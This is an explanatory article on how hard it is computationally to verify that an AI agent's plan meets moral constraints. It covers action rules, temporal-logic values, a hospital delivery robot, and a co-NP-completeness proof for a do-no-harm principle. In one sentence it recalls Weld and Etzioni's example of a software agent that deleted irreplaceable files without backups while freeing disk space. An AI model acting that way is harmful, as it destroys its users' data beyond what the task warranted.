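# How hard is it to verify that an AI agent's plan satisfies moral constraints?

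## What does it mean to check a plan against a moral constraint?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into programs. Checking a plan against a moral constraint belongs to both fields. It means deciding whether the plan is permissible, given a description of the situation and a constraint such as "cause no harm" or "choose what is best overall". Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take, can be used to measure how hard this is. The difficulty varies enormously from one constraint to another, mainly because some constraints concern the plan alone and others require comparing it with a great many alternatives.

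Verifying that a plan is permissible is a different task from finding a permissible plan. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes a planning algorithm as taking three inputs (the world, the goal and the possible actions) and producing a sequence of actions. A verifier starts with that sequence. Verification also doesn't settle which moral theory is right. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute prohibitions can check the same plan, make no errors in computation, and get opposite answers.

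*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Checking whether a plan reaches its goal is similar, since we can simulate the plan and see whether the goal is true at the end. Permissibility is harder to check when it requires the plan to do the best that anyone could have done, because that depends on alternatives that nobody has proposed and that the plan itself doesn't list.

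### The planning task

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended moral judgment from single actions to whole plans. This required an exact language for describing situations, in which a planning task has four parts, written Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩.

V is a finite set of state variables, each with a finite list of possible values. For example, a lever may be left or right. A fact pairs a variable with a value (lever = left), and a state gives every variable one value. The initial state is s₀, and the goal s⋆ usually gives values for only a few variables.

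A is the set of actions. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and an effect, which changes some variables. Effects can be conditional. For example, pouring ammonia into a bucket produces toxic gas only if the bucket already holds bleach. There is also an empty action, which has no precondition and changes nothing.

Lindner and colleagues model changes that happen without the agent as exogenous events. Each event has a list of time points at which it occurs if its precondition holds. At each step, the agent's action takes effect first, then all the events due at that time, and the result is the next state. If the agent runs out of actions before the last event is due, empty actions fill the remaining steps so that later events can still occur. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's precondition holds when the action is taken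 and the final state satisfies the goal. In this formalism, the initial state is fully known and an action in a given state has exactly one outcome.

Moral questions are often about what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and colleagues model this by replacing an action with the empty action and running the resulting subplan. Suppose a plan is to unlock a door and walk through it. Without the unlocking, walking through is impossible, and the whole sequence would ordinarily count as inapplicable. For these comparisons, they skip any action whose precondition fails and continue with the rest. The remaining actions may then have different effects than in the original plan, because the conditions that determine those effects may have changed.

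So far nothing in the task is good or bad. The moral content comes from a utility function u, which gives a number to every action open to the agent and to every fact. Negative numbers mark what is morally bad, zero what is indifferent, positive numbers what is good, and a fact with a negative number is a harmful fact. The value of a state is the sum over the facts that hold in it:

u(s) = Σ u(v=d), over all facts v=d true in s.

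A person has to supply these numbers. Lindner and colleagues do not require them to be consistent with one another, so an action may count as bad even if all its effects are good, because some moral theories judge acts without regard to their consequences. The sum omits the values of the actions and anything that happened along the way but left no trace in the final state. A modeller who cares about injuries that later heal must add a fact, such as "someone was hurt", that becomes true at the injury and stays true.

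### Two small models

Lindner and colleagues try out their definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the classical version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person.

The model has four variables. *Man* (the one person) and *men* (the five, as a unit) are each alive or dead, the lever is left or right, and the tram is at the start, on the left track or on the right track. At first everyone is alive, the tram is at the start and the lever points right, towards the five. The only real action is *pull*, which flips the lever. The exogenous event *advance* occurs at times 1 and 2. At time 1 it moves the tram onto the track the lever selects, and at time 2 the tram kills whoever is on that track. The goal is for the five to be alive. Only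 a pull at time 0 achieves this, because the tram has passed the switch by the next opportunity to pull.

The one man's survival has a value of +1 and his death −1, while the survival of the five has a value of +5 and their deaths −5. Everything else, including the act of pulling, has a value of zero.

In the footbridge version, a big man stands on a bridge over the track, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the tram. Two variables are enough, one for whether the man is on the bridge or dead on the track and one for whether the five are alive or dead. The action *push* requires the man to be on the bridge and leaves him dead on the track. *Advance* occurs once, at time 1, and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The values of the outcomes mirror those in the trolley case, but the action now has a value of its own, u(push) = −1.

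| Model and choice | Final facts with a value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, pull | man dead (−1), five alive (+5) | 4 |
| Trolley, do nothing | man alive (+1), five dead (−5) | −4 |
| Footbridge, push | man dead on the track (−1), five alive (+5) | 4 |
| Footbridge, do nothing | man on the bridge (+1), five dead (−5) | −4 |

The totals include only facts, so the −1 for pushing does not appear in them. A constraint that depends only on final totals must therefore treat the two cases alike, although many people judge them differently. To separate the cases, a constraint must also depend on something else, such as the badness of the act or the part that the man's death plays in the rescue. (Doing nothing misses the goal in both models, so strictly it is not a plan, but Lindner and colleagues call it the empty plan and judge it along with the others.)

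The result of a check depends on the values the modeller chooses. If the values for the one man in the trolley model were changed from ±1 to ±20, pulling would end at −20 + 5 = −15 and doing nothing at 20 − 5 = 15. Pulling to save the five would then fail a check for the best outcome, though the arithmetic would still be correct. Verification establishes that a plan fits the stated values, but someone has to defend those values separately.

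### Why size matters

Both models are small enough to solve in one's head. The trolley model has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 conceivable states, most of which never arise. But the number of states multiplies with every new variable. A model with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, twenty give 1,048,576, and three hundred give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, even though a list of three hundred variables fits on a few pages. For a delivery robot in a building with twenty doors, each open or shut, the doors alone produce over a million states.

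For this reason, complexity theorists measure how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. They sort yes/no problems into classes, five of which matter here.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. These problems count as tractable. Checking whether a plan reaches its goal is in P, because stepping through the plan once gives the answer.

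NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short witness, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group by looking at only 44,850 pairs. In planning, "is there a plan of at most fifty steps?" is also in NP, and the plan is the witness.

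co-NP is the mirror image: here it is every "no" that has a short witness. Ask whether Facebook is free of such groups, and a single group of 300 mutual friends proves that it is not. If it is free of them, nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works in general. Assurances that nothing is wrong with a plan often have this shape. One counterexample refutes them, and confirming them seems to mean ruling out every possible counterexample.

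PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard planning example is deciding whether a task has any plan at all, with no limit on the number of steps. The plan may be far too long to serve as a witness. For example, suppose twenty switches in a row work like the digits of a binary counter. The agent may turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Going from all off to all on takes 1,048,575 actions, though the description of the task is about a page long. A program with modest memory can still determine whether a plan exists, because it can reuse the same memory during its search.

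2EXPTIME, finally, allows doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about four billion steps, and for n = 10 the number of steps has 309 digits. Problems this hard can arise when the environment responds to the agent's actions. For example, a robot might work in an office where people move about as they please, under a rule that every parcel must eventually arrive and the robot must never enter an occupied room. The problem is to decide whether the robot has a strategy, a way of choosing each next action from what has happened so far, that satisfies the rule whatever the people do. If the rule may be any formula of linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a formal language for "never" and "eventually" conditions, this problem is among the hardest in 2EXPTIME.

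### Reductions and completeness

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, the earlier problem of finding 300 mutual friends can be translated into finding 300 people of whom no two are friends, by turning every friendship into a non-friendship and vice versa. A fast program for finding strangers could therefore find mutual friends quickly too, so finding strangers is at least as hard as finding friends.

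If every action and every fact in a planning task is given the value zero, no plan does harm, so finding a harmless plan is the same as finding any plan. Since this can be done for any planning task, finding a harmless plan is at least as hard as ordinary planning.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. That makes it one of the hardest problems in the class, because an efficient algorithm for it would give one for all the others. The standard example for NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", each an "or" of three variables or their negations, for example (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w). Making x and z true satisfies this one. With hundreds of variables and clauses, a choice that satisfies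 one clause can break another, and the answer is no longer obvious at a glance. According to Fortnow's post, the Facebook problem, colouring a map with three colours and tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to 3-SAT, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

### What is proved and what is only believed

P lies inside both NP and co-NP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside 2EXPTIME. P and 2EXPTIME are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem.

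The evidence is weaker for the classes between P and PSPACE. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published a proof. Experts disagree on how near a proof is. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. Aaronson (2026) felt for the first time that a proof was "not far" when he wrote *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, just after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. If P and NP turned out to be equal, co-NP would equal them too, and every co-NP-complete check would become tractable in theory, though PSPACE-complete checks might still be hard.

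Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. OpenAI then proved this assumption false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. That is less than fully exponential but still far more than polynomial. The algorithm does not help anyone solve formulas in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the version with the best bound remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

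Problems that are hard in theory can also be easy in practice. All these classes describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size. An algorithm may handle nearly every input that people care about and still fail on a few, and Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems that matter. If P ≠ NP, no method for a co-NP-complete check is both correct and fast on every input, but a particular plan, even a long one, may still be easy to check.

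### Why one cannot judge the actions one at a time

Much of this difficulty arises because a verifier can't always approve or reject each action in a plan separately. If it could, a plan with a hundred actions would need only a hundred small checks. But a good plan may have to make things worse before it makes them better. Lindner and colleagues make this point for utilitarian reasoning, where a plan may have to give up some utility early to gain far more later.

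Suppose a maintenance robot looks after a cracked footbridge. The bridge counts +2 when open and −2 when closed, and the crack counts −10 until it is repaired and +10 afterward. The robot can repair the bridge only when it is closed. The initial total is 2 − 10 = −8. Closing the bridge lowers the total to −12, repairing it raises the total to 8, and reopening it raises the total to 12. A verifier that rejected every action that lowers the total would stop the robot from closing the bridge, and people would keep walking over the crack.

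A verifier that checks each action in isolation can also make the opposite error and pass a harmful plan whose actions are each harmless alone. Pouring bleach into an empty bucket is harmless, and so is pouring ammonia into one, but a plan that pours both into the same bucket would fill the room with toxic gas. Checking actions separately works only for constraints on the acts themselves, such as "never push anyone", because a plan satisfies such a constraint if each of its actions does. For other constraints, the verifier has to consider what the actions do together and, depending on the constraint, what would have happened without some of them or under a different plan.

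Researchers have worried about how much computation such checks require since they first tried to give planners a rule against harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, while remaining computationally tractable. One of their examples was a software agent that was told to free up disk space and deleted irreplaceable files without backing them up.

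## Which moral constraints can be checked quickly?

A moral constraint is quick to check when it concerns only the plan itself or the one course of events the plan produces, because the checker doesn't have to consider any other plan. Examples include rules about which actions a plan may contain, minimum standards for the outcome, and conditions on what happens along the way. Each of these can be checked in polynomial time.

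### Rules about actions

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences. Lindner and colleagues turn it into a condition on plans. Under their deontological principle, a plan a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ is permissible if and only if

u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i from 0 to n − 1,

which means that each action must be morally good or indifferent. The checker goes through the plan once, looks up the value of each action and stops if it finds a negative one. The time grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The checker doesn't have to simulate anything, and it needs no information about the initial state or the exogenous events. A filter that compares a language-model agent's commands with a list of forbidden ones works the same way.

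In the trolley model, pulling the lever is permissible because it has a value of 0, while pushing the man off the footbridge is impermissible because it has a value of −1. The principle therefore distinguishes two plans whose final states both total 4. But the difference comes entirely from the −1, which rests on Lindner and colleagues' assumption that pushing is inherently bad, and nothing else in the model supports or contradicts that assumption.

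An action also has the same value in all circumstances. If pouring ammonia into the bucket has a negative value, the principle forbids it even when the bucket is empty, and if the value is zero, the principle allows it even when the bucket holds bleach. A modeller can split the action into a bad version, with the precondition that the bucket holds bleach, and a harmless version, with the precondition that it doesn't. This works for one circumstance, but ten independent yes/no circumstances could require 1,024 versions of the action.

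### A minimum for the outcome

A constraint can instead require the final state's utility to exceed a threshold. Lindner and colleagues use u(sₙ) > 0 as one condition in their version of the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about when harmful side effects are acceptable. Checking this condition takes one simulation of the plan, as checking the goal does, plus a sum over the facts in the final state, so the check is also in P.

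Pulling the lever and pushing the man both pass with a total of 4, while doing nothing fails with −4. This threshold is much weaker than requiring the best outcome. A plan with a total of 1 passes even if another plan would have reached 100, so the checker can ignore other plans.

The result now depends on where the modeller puts zero. If survival in the trolley model counts as 0, as the normal state of affairs, while the deaths still count as −1 and −5, then pulling scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. A utilitarian comparing the two would still prefer pulling, but pulling now fails the threshold.

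### Conditions on the whole history

In a planning task, a plan produces exactly one history: a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ with an action between each state and the next. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, propose to write an agent's values as LTLf formulas about this history. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the standard definitions. Formulas combine basic facts with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators about time:

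- "next φ" is true in a state if there is a next state and φ is true in it;
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or in some later state, and φ is true in every state from now until just before that one;
- "eventually φ" is true if φ is true now or in some later state;
- "always φ" is true if φ is true now and in every later state.

A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true in s₀. Because the history ends, "always eventually φ" means only that φ is true in the last state, whereas over an endless history it would mean that φ keeps recurring. The rule "always (if the door is open, then eventually the door is shut)" is useful for both kinds of history.

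In a later paper, *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker let formulas mention actions as well as facts. A ban on pushing becomes "always not (the robot pushes)", so rules about acts and rules about outcomes can be written in the same language. Their example is a childcare robot that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Each child should end up with at least one toy, both should end up with the same number, and nobody should ever take a toy from someone else.

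To check a plan, a program first simulates it to obtain the history, then evaluates each formula on that history. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, explain why it helps to start from the last state and work backwards. At each state, the program records whether each part of the formula is true, using the facts in that state and the answers already recorded for the next state. For example, "φ until ψ" is true in a state if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and "φ until ψ" is true in the next state. A formula with ten parts and a history of 1,000 states require about 10,000 answers, each of which takes a few operations. A program that recalculated the inner parts each time instead of recording them could multiply its work with every nested "until".

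Kuhtz and Finkbeiner also proved that many processors can share this work efficiently. Their result extends to formulas about the past, such as "the robot never sounds its horn unless it has asked first", and to formulas with time limits, such as "the path is clear within ten steps".

These checks are fast only when there is a particular history to evaluate. De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding whether some history satisfies a given LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, because a formula can encode a planning task by being true only of histories that reach the goal.

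### Ranked values and the hospital robot

Values can conflict. If the childcare robot has only one toy to give away, it cannot both give each child a toy and treat the children equally. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into priority levels. To compare two plans, a checker first finds which top-level formulas each satisfies. If one plan satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more, it is better and the comparison ends. If both satisfy exactly the same formulas, the checker moves down a level. If each satisfies a formula that the other violates, neither plan is better. This would happen if the robot had to give its only toy to either Adam or Beth, and "Adam has a toy" and "Beth has a toy" were both on the top level.

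One could avoid such deadlocks by giving each value a weight and adding up the weights. Grandi, Lorini and Parker reject this because enough minor values, such as politeness, could then outweigh a major one, such as safety. They prefer to keep the values in levels and count how many formulas each plan satisfies at each level. This makes any two plans comparable, but it treats all the values on a level as equally important.

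Grandi and colleagues proved in 2022 that comparing two plans under ranked values is in P. Their proof uses a procedure that simulates both plans, evaluates every formula on both histories, and compares the results from the top level down until one level determines which plan is better.

Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It has two possible plans. It can ask the person to move and then continue, which works but causes a delay, or it can sound a loud air horn and then continue, which clears the way at once but annoys people. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

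| Formula | Ask, then move | Horn, then move (far from theatre) | Horn, then move (near theatre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always not dangerous | true | true | false |
| Always not annoying | true | false | false |
| Eventually at destination | true | true | true |
| Eventually at destination without delay | false | true | true |

The goals share a level of their own, and a setting determines its rank. For an ordinary delivery, the goals rank last. Far from the theatre, the two plans tie on danger and asking causes less annoyance, so the robot should ask, regardless of the delay. For an urgent delivery to surgery, Grandi and colleagues rank the goals between danger and annoyance. The plans still tie on danger, but only sounding the horn gets the blood there without delay, so the robot should sound it. Near the theatre, however, sounding the horn violates the top value, so the robot should ask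 even if the delivery is urgent. If the goals ranked first, the robot would sound the horn there too, which is why Grandi and colleagues recommend ruling that setting out.

When one plan beats the other, a single level always decides the comparison, so the checker can also report the reason. Here, the horn lost because it was dangerous. The result covers only these two plans, and deciding whether any better plan exists is far harder.

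### Who makes the moral judgement?

These checks are fast because somebody has already made the difficult judgements and written them into the model. No fact in the hospital model represents urgency, so a person has to decide that a delivery is urgent and change the setting. That changes which plan is better, even though both histories stay the same. Similarly, the childcare robot with one toy should give it away if the top value is that each child has a toy, but keep it if the top value is equality. Grandi, Lorini and Parker deliberately take no position on where values should come from. A check's being in P therefore describes only how long the computation takes once people have settled what is wrong, not how hard it was to settle.

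One can reply that somebody has to make these judgements anyway, and that explicit labels at least let others inspect and dispute them. A nurse who thinks the horn is also dangerous on the wards can point to the line in the model that limits the danger to the operating theatre. This reply is convincing for a label like u(push) = −1, but less convincing for temporal formulas, because people often misread them.

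Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would guarantee that a team won a game of capture the flag. On average, participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They tended to approve the constraints, and were wrong more often than right when the constraints allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. In a follow-up by Hurley and colleagues (2024), accuracy was 65%, and active learning exercises did not significantly improve it. Both tasks were harder than reading one rule, because participants had to consider every plan the constraints allowed.

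*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested shorter formulas on people at or connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. About 34% of the formulas respondents wrote were wrong, as were 20% of their descriptions of given formulas. One common mistake was leaving out "always", which would be serious in the hospital model. Without "always", the formula "not dangerous" applies only to the initial state, so the robot could later sound its horn beside the operating theatre and still pass.

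The same respondents were wrong only 8% of the time when they judged whether a particular history satisfied a formula. Showing people examples may therefore work better than asking them to approve formulas. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which users accept or reject sample histories, and each answer rules out some of the formulas they might have meant. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, the tool translated requirements more accurately than competing methods and reduced the work of checking the translations by a factor of up to 10.83.

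### What a single history leaves out

No LTLf formula can express what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot opens a valve in a dry cellar, and one step later the cellar is under water. In one model, the water came through the valve. In another, the valve is harmless, and an exogenous event, a burst main, floods the cellar at time 1 whatever the robot does. If neither model has a variable for the main, the two histories are identical: valve shut and cellar dry, then valve open and cellar under water, so every LTLf formula has the same truth value in both. But if the robot had left the valve shut, the cellar would have stayed dry only in the first model.

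A modeller could add a fact such as "the robot flooded the cellar" and forbid it, but then the modeller, not the checker, has determined who caused the flood. De Giacomo and Vardi describe the underlying limitation, which is that logics of this kind concern the runs that happen, not those that are possible. A formula can require that the path was clear whenever the robot moved, but it cannot express that the robot could have moved and didn't.

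*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) shows what is needed to add counterfactual statements to temporal logic. It builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, when B holds in the situations where A holds that are most similar to the actual one. Evaluating the statement for a history therefore requires comparing how close other histories are to it.

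Counterfactuals are easier to check in planning tasks of the kind used here, because replacing particular actions with the empty action leads to exactly one alternative history. A checker needs only one more simulation to find out whether the cellar would have stayed dry if the robot had done nothing, and the check remains in P. Checking can take much longer when a constraint covers every way of leaving out some of the actions, because a plan with thirty actions has more than a billion subplans.

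## How hard is it to check that a plan does no harm?

"Do no harm" is harder to check than any of the constraints discussed so far. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking their version of the rule, which covers every subplan, is co-NP-complete. Under other definitions of harm, the check may take only one simulation, or it may be even harder.

### The do-no-harm principle

Under Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle, a plan with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if

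every harmful fact that holds in sₙ also holds in the final state of every subplan.

The principle therefore permits a plan that ends in harm, as long as skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any of that harm. The subplans do not have to reach the goal, so the principle can forbid the only plan that does.

In the trolley model, pulling the lever kills the one man. The plan's only other subplan is to do nothing, and then he lives. Pulling the lever is therefore impermissible, even though it saves five people. Pushing the man off the footbridge is impermissible for the same reason. Doing nothing is permissible in both models, although five people die, because there are no actions to leave out. Checking a rule that also required the agent to prevent harm would mean comparing the plan with entirely different plans, which is a much harder problem.

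### Why the checker has to consider sets of actions

A checker that skips each action in turn to see whether the harm disappears can miss some harms. Suppose a robot opens two valves in a cellar, and either one alone would flood it. If the robot had left one valve shut, the other would still have flooded the cellar, so the checker would find that neither action made a difference and would pass the plan. To find the harm, it has to skip both actions together.

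Comparing the plan with doing nothing would solve the problem of the valves, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a floor is wet at the start, and a robot dries it and later spills water on it. The floor would also have been wet if the robot had done nothing, but it would have been dry if the robot had skipped only the spill. Lindner and colleagues use a case like this to justify considering every subset of the actions. In their view, the robot left things no worse than they were at the start, but it reached a harmless state and then caused harm.

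A similar jump in difficulty occurs in planning without any moral constraint. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) reports that a program can quickly test whether a plan remains executable without one particular action, but that deciding whether *k* actions can be removed at once is NP-complete.

The number of subplans doesn't prove that the check is hard. A large city also has too many routes to try one by one, but navigation software can still find the shortest. Lindner and colleagues needed a reduction to show that a comparably fast method is unlikely to exist for this check.

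### The proof

The easier half of the proof shows that the problem is in co-NP. If a plan is impermissible, a short witness can prove it. The witness consists of a harmful fact and a list of actions to skip. A checker simulates the full plan to confirm that the fact holds at the end, then simulates the plan without those actions to confirm that it doesn't.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as any in co-NP. Lindner and colleagues translate 3-SAT, the problem of making a formula of three-part clauses true, into a question about harm. For a formula with variables v₁, …, vₙ and m clauses, they build a planning task with the variables v₁, …, vₙ, one variable cⱼ for each clause, a goal variable g and a variable b. It may help to think of b as a safety barrier, which is up when b is true. Every variable is false at the start, so the barrier is down. "Barrier down" has the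 value −1 and is the only harmful fact, and everything else has the value zero. The actions have no preconditions:

- Vᵢ makes vᵢ true (there is one such action for each variable of the formula);
- Cⱼ makes cⱼ true if clause j is true at that moment (there is one for each clause);
- G makes g true and also raises the barrier if all of c₁, …, cₘ are true;
- B lowers the barrier.

The plan to check is V₁, …, Vₙ, C₁, …, Cₘ, G, B. It reaches the goal, and because B comes last, it ends with the barrier down. The plan is therefore impermissible exactly when some subplan ends with the barrier up.

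Such a subplan must skip B, because B would lower the barrier again. It must keep G, because nothing else raises the barrier, and every Cⱼ, because G raises the barrier only if all the clause variables are true. It can keep or skip each Vᵢ. The variable vᵢ is true if the subplan keeps Vᵢ and false otherwise, so each choice of which Vᵢ to keep corresponds to one assignment of truth values to the formula's variables. The barrier goes up if and only if that assignment makes every clause true. The plan is therefore impermissible if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

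The plan has only n + m + 2 actions, and a program can write it down quickly from the formula. A fast method for detecting impermissible plans would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. This makes deciding impermissibility NP-hard, so deciding permissibility is co-NP-hard. Together with the first half, this shows that deciding permissibility is co-NP-complete.

The published proof contains two small errors, but both are easy to correct and the theorem still holds. They appear in the 2019 paper and in the workshop version by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018). As printed, G makes b false instead of true. The barrier would then stay down in every subplan, and the plan would be permissible whatever the formula was. The proof also concludes that impermissibility is co-NP-hard, although the argument shows that it is NP-hard.

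### A worked example

For example, the formula (v₁ or v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₂ or not v₃) is true whenever the three variables are not all the same. The plan is V₁, V₂, V₃, C₁, C₂, G, B. The full plan makes all three variables true, so the second clause is false. C₂ therefore has no effect, G doesn't raise the barrier, and B leaves the barrier down.

| Skip | v₁, v₂, v₃ | c₁ | c₂ | Barrier after G | Barrier at the end |
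|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true, true, true | true | false | down | down |
| B | true, true, true | true | false | down | down |
| V₁ | false, true, true | true | true | up | down |
| V₁ and B | false, true, true | true | true | up | up |
| Everything | false, false, false | false | false | down | down |

Skipping both V₁ and B avoids the harm, so the plan is impermissible. Skipping only one of them doesn't avoid it, and neither does skipping everything. Of the 128 subplans, only six end with the barrier up, one for each assignment that satisfies the formula.

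If no assignment satisfies a formula, the plan built from it is permissible. For example, with three variables, one can write eight clauses that differ only in which variables have a "not" in front. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so no assignment satisfies all eight. The corresponding plan has thirteen actions and 8,192 subplans, all of which end with the barrier down. Here a short argument about the formula makes checking each subplan unnecessary, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has such an argument.

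### Weld and Etzioni's two rules

Weld and Etzioni wanted a rule against harm that a planner could apply quickly, so they defined two kinds of constraint. *Dont-disturb* requires that a condition that holds in the initial state still hold after every action. In one of their examples, every file must either still exist or have a backup on tape. *Restore* is weaker and applies only to the final state, so a software agent may decompress files while it searches them if it compresses them again afterward. *Dont-disturb* takes priority over the agent's goal, and the goal takes priority over *restore*.

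Both rules use the initial state as their standard. If a private file is already readable by others, a *dont-disturb* rule against making files readable does not require the agent to protect it. Weld and Etzioni chose this standard partly so that rules could never contradict one another. An agent can obey any set of *dont-disturb* rules by changing nothing. No algorithm can decide in general whether a set of more ordinary rules, which require certain conditions to hold during the plan, is consistent.

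The rules differ from the do-no-harm principle on harm that was present at the start and on harm that the agent later repairs. Suppose the harmful fact is a wet floor, and the goal has nothing to do with the floor.

| What happens | Do-no-harm principle | *Dont-disturb* | *Restore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor wet at first; robot dries it, then spills water on it | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Floor dry at first; robot wets it, then dries it | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
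| Floor dry at first; robot wets it and leaves it wet | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The right verdict in the first row isn't obvious. If a robot bandages a bleeding person and then tears the bandage off, most people would say it has harmed the person, even though they are bleeding no more than before. But suppose a robot tests a warning light by switching it on and off again, in a model where "light off" is a harmful fact. Skipping the last step would have left the light on, so the do-no-harm principle forbids the test. In such cases the principle works as a limited duty to help, because an agent may ignore a harm but its plan may not remove the harm and then bring it back.

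Checking either of Weld and Etzioni's rules on a finished plan takes one simulation. Their planner also tests each new action before adding it, which takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint. The do-no-harm principle may therefore be hard to check only because it treats harm that was there at the start so strictly. The hardness proof does rely on such harm, since the barrier is down at first, G may raise it, and B lowers it again.

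However, exempting initial harm would not make the principle easy to check. We can change the proof so that the barrier is raised at the start and an exogenous event lowers it at time 1, whatever the agent does. The initial state contains no harm, the rest of the proof works as before, and the check is still co-NP-complete. Weld and Etzioni's rules are quick to check because they compare the plan with a single fixed standard, not because they exempt initial harm.

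That standard causes a problem when things can change without the agent acting. In the trolley model, everyone is alive at the start and somebody dies whatever the bystander does. A *dont-disturb* rule protecting all six people would therefore rule out both pulling the lever and doing nothing. Weld and Etzioni avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change, which is true of hardly any real environment.

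### Harm that would have happened anyway

Leaving out actions can also give the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps are close together, one housing refugees and the other housing rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had done nothing, the rebels would have killed them, so the refugees die in every subplan and the bombing passes the do-no-harm principle, even though the drone clearly harmed them.

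To handle such cases, Beckers and colleagues use causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the others, without circularity. Background variables, which the model doesn't explain, receive their values from outside. For the drone, the equations could be:

- the rebels kill the refugees if the drone has not already bombed them;
- the refugees are dead if the drone bombs them or the rebels kill them.

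In the actual course of events, the drone bombs the refugees, the rebels therefore kill nobody, and the refugees are dead.

An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome happened. Second, the outcome would have been different if X had had another value while some set of other variables, W, kept their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary "but for" test, that the outcome would not have happened without the event. In the drone example, the checker may hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived if the drone hadn't bombed the camp, so the bombing caused their deaths.

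Causing a bad outcome isn't yet the same as causing harm. Beckers and colleagues add a default utility d, the level of well-being that a person could normally expect. An event harms someone if

- the person's actual utility is below d, and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show why the default matters with the example of a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and since a 20% tip is customary, the default is 0.2. If Alice has $30 in cash and tips $20, the waiter would have been better off with $30, but she hasn't harmed him. If she has only $5 and tips $1, she has. The amount of harm is

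max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where o is the actual outcome and o′ the better alternative. Here it is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. When several alternatives qualify, the largest amount counts.

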